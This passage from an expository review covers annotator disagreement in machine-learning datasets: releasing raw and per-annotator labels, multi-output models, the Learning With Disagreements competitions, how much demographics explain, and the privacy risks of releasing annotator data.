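A project can avoid part of the problem by telling raters what to do when two answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option. Otherwise, it can ask raters for every reasonable answer, similar to what Pavlovic and colleagues did for handwritten digits. This takes raters more effort, but may not be necessary for the whole dataset. When the researchers used both kinds of rating on only 100 items to estimate how single choices relate to reasonable answers, the selected judges were almost as good. That estimate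 relied on simulated human answers, so real raters might require a larger sample.

Like human annotators, language models used as judges are inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* found that models gave the same text different scores in different runs, and that in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. A single run can therefore make one judge look better than another by chance. Guerdan and colleagues repeated each rating, which reduces this risk and provides the probabilities needed for a soft metric.

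## What later studies can do with raw labels

Later researchers can correct a score for annotators' slips, or compare a model with the full range of human answers, only if the dataset's makers published more than the gold labels. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) distinguish four forms of release. Most datasets contain only the gold label. Some give the share of votes for each label, as Jigsaw did with a set of toxic comments in 2018. Others list every annotator's labels under an anonymous number, as Jigsaw did in 2019. The fullest releases add information about the annotators, such as age, gender or political affiliation. A release can also include confidence ratings.

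| What the release contains | Disagreement on an item | An annotator's habits | Differences between groups | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label only | no | no | no | no |
| Share of votes | yes | no | no | no |
| Labels with anonymous annotator numbers | yes | yes | no | only if people repeated items |
| The same, with demographics or confidence | yes | yes | only with demographics | only if people repeated items |

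Without annotator numbers, a list of individual labels contains no more information than the vote share.

Some research on annotators' consistency and confidence was possible only because earlier datasets were released with raw labels. Gordon and colleagues estimated flip probabilities from repeated labels in Jigsaw's data, Abercrombie and colleagues chose disputed items from older datasets for their retest, and Wu and colleagues built soft labels from confidence ratings that Mu and colleagues had collected.

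### Whose labels the majority reflects

Prabhakaran and colleagues used raw labels to test whether majority labels reflect all annotators equally well. They turned three datasets into eight yes-or-no tasks: one for hate speech, one for positive sentiment and six for emotions.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on the social network Gab | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 |
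| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 |
| GoEmotions | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 |

Cohen's kappa was used to measure each annotator's agreement with the majority labels on the same items. For disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. For sentiment, more than 450 annotators, about a third, also had very low agreement with the majority.

Chance probably accounts for some of these low scores. The sentiment annotators gave an average of 40 labels each. If "yes" and "no" are about equally common, a kappa of 0.4 based on 40 labels has a margin of error of nearly 0.3. Kappa is also unstable for rare labels, such as disgust in GoEmotions. But each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, which inflates their agreement with it.

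Only the sentiment dataset included annotator demographics. White annotators' agreement with the majority label averaged a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The published test result implies about 2,390 scores, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so the p-value needs checking.

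The racial gap is also small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black annotator would have a lower kappa than a randomly chosen white annotator about 55% of the time. There is therefore stronger evidence that majority labels under-represent some individuals than that they under-represent a racial group.

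Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish each annotator's labels, preferably under anonymous numbers, and add annotators' demographics where they can do so responsibly. They also recommend documenting how annotators were recruited and selected and how items were assigned.

### Models with one output per annotator

Researchers can use raw labels to train a model that predicts each annotator's answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with the posts from Gab. A shared language model, BERT, reads each post, and 18 small output layers each predict one annotator's label. Each post trains the shared model and only the layers of the annotators who labelled it. To give a single answer, the model takes a majority vote of its 18 predictions.

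The researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on majority labels and with 18 separate models, one per annotator. They scored all three approaches against the majority label.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 21 minutes |
| Separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158 minutes |
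| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22 minutes |

The shared model had the highest F1 and took hardly any longer to train than the ordinary one. Part of its advantage may come from flagging fewer posts. The precision and recall figures imply that the ordinary model flagged about 39% more posts than the annotators' majority did, and the shared model about 2% more. Raising the ordinary model's threshold for calling a post hateful might have narrowed the gap.

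The 18 predictions also show how much disagreement the model expects. Davani and colleagues measured this as

(yes votes × no votes) / (all votes)²

which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.24 for a three-to-two split and 0.25 for an even one. It tracked real disagreement between annotators better than the ordinary model's own probabilities did. It averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority and 0.170 when it did not, so a platform could use it to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

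On GoEmotions, the shared model beat the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had given fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had never used a particular emotion label, so their output layers had no examples of that emotion to learn from. When Davani and colleagues removed those 29, the shared model did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

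In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators who tend to agree, so that each output layer learns from several people. The method needs only anonymous annotator IDs. They collected 40 datasets in 18 languages, 15 of which had enough annotators to group. With a shared model, using one output layer per group gave a higher macro-F1 than using one per annotator on 11 of the 15.

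Some of the largest gains are weak evidence that grouping annotators helps, because the models without grouping had barely learned the task. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one annotator gave 7,982 labels and another only 676. Macro-F1 was 23.5 for the model trained on majority labels, 25.1 for the one with an output per annotator and 62.5 for the one with an output per group. But 55% of the texts are negative, and a model that labelled every text negative would score about 23.7.

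*SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a separate output for each annotator and fills in their missing labels. Suppose Ana and Ben have labelled a video clip but Chloe has not. The method uses Cohen's kappa to measure how well Ana and Ben each agree with Chloe on other clips. It then averages the model's predictions for Ana and Ben, giving more weight to the one who agrees more with Chloe, and trains Chloe's output on the resulting soft label. If this soft label strongly favours one answer, the method records that answer as Chloe's and recalculates the agreement between annotators.

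Zhang and colleagues tested this on clips that ten graduate students had labelled by emotion. Each student had left 76% to 91% of the clips unlabelled. Filling the gaps raised average accuracy at predicting a student's own labels from 0.81–0.86 to 0.86–0.90, depending on the type of model. When the researchers removed a further 40% of the labels, the best model's accuracy fell to 0.75 with gap-filling and 0.68 without. The method therefore makes up for only part of the missing data. It also assumes that people who agree on some clips will agree on others, which could erase the differences that a per-annotator model is meant to capture.

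Some annotators are hard to predict even when they have provided many labels. In an older version of the dataset, ten people had labelled about a fifth of the clips and three had labelled nearly all of them. Without gap-filling, the models' accuracy was at least 0.86 for each of the ten but only 0.35 to 0.61 for the three.

### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, the Learning With Disagreements competitions have given research teams common datasets for testing systems that model disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions. The 2021 edition combined six existing datasets of text and images. More than 100 teams downloaded them, but few submitted results. In 2023, the organisers switched to subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, and 30 teams submitted predictions. Fifteen teams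 took part in the 2025 edition.

In 2025, teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, each annotator's own label, or both. The table shows the results for individual labels. The score for irony and entailment is an error rate, and the score for sarcasm and paraphrases is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale. Lower is better for both.

| Task | Annotators | Always giving the most frequent label | Best system |
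|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Entailment | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The improvement was smallest on irony. The paraphrase and entailment datasets each have only four annotators, who labelled all or nearly all of the items, so a system can learn a lot about each person. The best systems on these two datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. A system can sometimes infer the label from the explanation, so error rates may not be as low on datasets without explanations.

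The three highest-ranked teams all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution. One of them, in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed a language model ten examples of each annotator's past labels and found that the combined predictions made competitive soft labels. Knowing which annotator gave each label can therefore be useful even to researchers who only want to predict the vote share.

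A system's apparent quality also depends on which target the evaluator chooses. On irony, one team's predicted distributions were better than the simple baseline (an average distance of 0.466 versus 0.518), but its predictions of individual labels were worse (an error rate of 0.414 versus 0.316).

Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict the labels of people it was not trained on. A platform would need that ability to represent its users and not just its annotators.

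### Predicting which items will divide people

Knowing in advance which items people would dispute could help a project spend its budget better. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models on three older datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language to predict, from the text alone, how much the ratings of each comment varied. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39 for offensive language, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity.

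They also measured how far annotators split into opposing camps:

opposition = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

Here "low", "middle" and "high" are the shares of annotators who chose each part of the scale. Six people rated a satirical tweet about Donald Trump and April Fools' Day. Three called it inoffensive and three called it offensive, which gives the maximum polarisation score of 1. If all six had chosen "maybe", the score would have been 0. The models predicted only about 0.4 for the most polarised comments, whose true scores were close to 1.

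Such comments are rare, so the models had few examples to learn from. Zhang and Çöltekin add that extreme splits may come from annotators' experiences and ideologies, which a comment's text doesn't reveal. Most of the toxic comments also had only about five ratings each. Variance calculated from so few ratings is imprecise, which limits how well any model can predict it.

On the simpler question of whether annotators disagreed at all, the models had an F1 of 0.92 for toxic comments. But annotators disagreed at least slightly on about 85% of these comments, so always predicting disagreement would give the same score.

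### How much do demographics explain?

Annotator demographics are the most sensitive part of a release, so the benefit of including them needs to be clear. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict individual annotators' labels. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

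They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people and started with a model that had one output per annotator. They then added a layer shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. The table shows macro-F1 for predicting individual labels when the groups were based on gender.

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
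|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences between the models was significant, for gender or any other attribute. The result applies to annotators whose past labels the model already has, so it doesn't show whether demographics would help when nothing else is known about an annotator.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 2,614 annotators and trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict individual ratings. Some versions received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some received an anonymous number identifying the annotator, and some received both. For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and the number improved them much more. Adding demographics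 to the number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, none of this information improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone.

Demographics helped the model mainly with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. The model could use that combination like an anonymous ID number to identify a particular person, instead of learning how people of that age or race tend to answer.

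Results from the competition were mostly similar. The winning team in 2025 gained a lot from using annotators' past labels and almost nothing from using their demographics, although another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model.

Other research does find differences between groups. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues, in which LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that group information might help more when the comments concern those groups, since their own data covered toxicity in general. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports that race helped to predict hate speech labels in an earlier study, but gender and education did not. Annotators' social media use and opinions about online toxicity also helped a great deal.

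A real difference between groups can be of little help in predicting individuals' answers. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 65% of one and 55% of the other find a comment offensive. A survey of 1,000 people from each group would almost certainly detect the difference. But the best guess for anyone in either group is "offensive", so knowing a person's group doesn't improve on the 60% overall accuracy of that guess. Group membership accounts for only about 1% of the variance in people's answers.

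Studying group differences requires a suitable design as well as demographic data about the annotators. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. In one part, 123 people from the United States each rated all 350 conversations, and the published analysis uses the ratings from 104 of those people. Because everyone rated the same conversations, differences between groups can't be due to one group having seen worse material. In the toxicity data that Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used, most comments had only five ratings, and different groups mostly rated different comments.

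### What a release can't restore

Publishing raw labels doesn't help with questions that the original project was not designed to answer. In 25 of the 40 datasets that Belay and colleagues used, the same three to five people labelled every item in the dataset. A researcher can study those people's habits in detail but can't draw conclusions about the populations they come from.

Many projects recruit extra annotators only for disputed items. Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023), in *Toxic language detection*, reviewed 54 publicly available Arabic datasets and found that projects with two annotators generally brought in a third to settle disagreements. This saves money but distorts the vote shares. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, two annotators will agree about it 52% of the time, making it look unanimous, while three would all agree only 28% of the time.

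The third annotator's record is misleading as well. On a yes-or-no task, someone who sees only disputed items will agree with exactly one of the other two each time, so their agreement with other annotators is 50%, however careful they are. A later researcher who doesn't know about the design might conclude that this person was guessing.

Some projects delete the evidence of disagreement. Bensalem and colleagues list four datasets whose makers removed items with conflicting labels, and one whose makers discarded all the labels from the annotator who agreed least with the others. The remaining labels make the task look easier than it was and the annotators look more alike than they were.

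Later studies usually can't measure self-consistency because few projects ask annotators to label the same item twice. A later team can recruit new annotators, but it can't find out whether the original ones would have given the same answers again.

Raw labels are also rare. Only six of the 54 Arabic datasets included every annotator's labels. One of the six, a dataset of misogynistic posts, was designed for studying disagreement and became part of the 2023 competition. Eight of the 54 gave the IDs of social media posts without their text, so a label becomes useless when someone deletes the post.

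That review's search ended in October 2023, and the availability of annotators' labels has since improved for some languages. Belay and colleagues obtained such labels for hate speech in 12 African languages from a 2025 project. But they still describe this kind of data as scarce, particularly in languages other than English.

### The case against releasing raw labels

Fleisig and colleagues call research "perspectivist" when it treats differences between annotators as meaningful information. They support this approach but list several problems it has not solved, including privacy and how to tell opinions from mistakes.

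Annotators can be identified even without their names if the release describes them in detail. Five age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education give 200 combinations. If 100 annotators were each equally likely to have any of these, about 61 would be the only person with their combination. In real populations some combinations are more common than others, and people from small minorities are the most likely to stand out. Someone who knows that a colleague took part could find that colleague's row and read their judgements on religion, race or politics.

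The risk of identifying annotators is greatest for small teams. The 2025 competition provided the age, gender, nationality and education of the four annotators behind each of two datasets. Anyone who knows such a team could probably work out which annotator is which.

In experiments by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, anonymous annotator numbers were more useful than demographics for predicting individuals' labels. A project can therefore leave out demographics and still support most of the research on annotators' habits. But research on whether majority labels leave out a particular group's views needs demographics, and minorities have the most to gain from that research. Fleisig and colleagues point out that collecting minorities' opinions also burdens them, which is hard to justify if the resulting systems don't serve them better.

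A different objection is that later researchers may mistake errors for opinions. An annotator who has misread the guidelines can be as consistent as one with a real opinion, and a per-annotator model will reproduce the mistake. Mistakes can also look like carelessness when they have another cause. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of Venezuelan image labellers who seemed to make errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

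Majority labels contain errors too, and nobody can trace them without the raw labels. With each annotator's labels, a researcher can check whether one person gave most of the unusual answers or several people misread the same instruction. Minority labels can still be errors, which is a good reason not to treat every one as a legitimate view, especially in a project that applies one written policy.

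Fleisig and colleagues also argue that researchers must decide which disagreements to accept. People might reasonably label a painting of a bird as "painting" or "bird", but not as "cat". For hate speech, the limits are much harder to set, and if researchers don't state them, others can't see a decision they might want to challenge. Fleisig and colleagues note that most perspectivist studies still score their models against majority labels. Belay and colleagues did so for all of their models, which makes it hard to tell how well those models represent the minority.

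The remaining objection is that people may misuse group averages. If a dataset shows that women find a type of joke more offensive than men do, a developer might instruct a language model to answer "as a woman" and treat the output as what women think. Orlikowski's two studies with colleagues suggest that the output would be a poor guide to any particular woman's labels. But withholding the data would also prevent anyone from showing how widely women's answers vary.

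### Practical safeguards

To reduce the privacy risk, dataset makers can give each annotator a new random number for every dataset, so that nobody can link their answers across projects. They can also replace exact ages with broad bands and keep demographics in a separate file that researchers must apply to use. DICES collected demographics only from annotators who had signed a consent form, and the annotators described themselves instead of having researchers assign them to groups.

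Broader categories, such as a single "other" for all the small ethnic groups, make annotators harder to identify but also make it impossible to study each group's views separately. A project can reduce this trade-off by asking only for information that is likely to affect the labels. For hate speech, a question about annotators' experience of online abuse might be more useful than one about their education.

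To help later users tell errors from opinions, Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items with clear answers and checking annotators' self-agreement, instead of removing people because they disagree with the majority. They also recommend limiting how many items one person can label, so that a few prolific annotators don't dominate the dataset.

The usefulness of raw labels to later studies depends largely on documentation. Fleisig and colleagues ask dataset makers to record how they selected annotators, how many items each person labelled and whose labels they removed. Dataset makers should also say whether disputed items received extra annotators, because vote shares are easy to misread without that information. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics, which can describe the whole group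 without linking any attribute to a particular person's labels.

A dataset can include both raw labels and a gold label. Each item in the competition's files has the individual labels with annotator numbers, the soft label and a single label. A developer who needs an ordinary accuracy score can use the single label, and a researcher who doubts that label can see which annotators disagreed.
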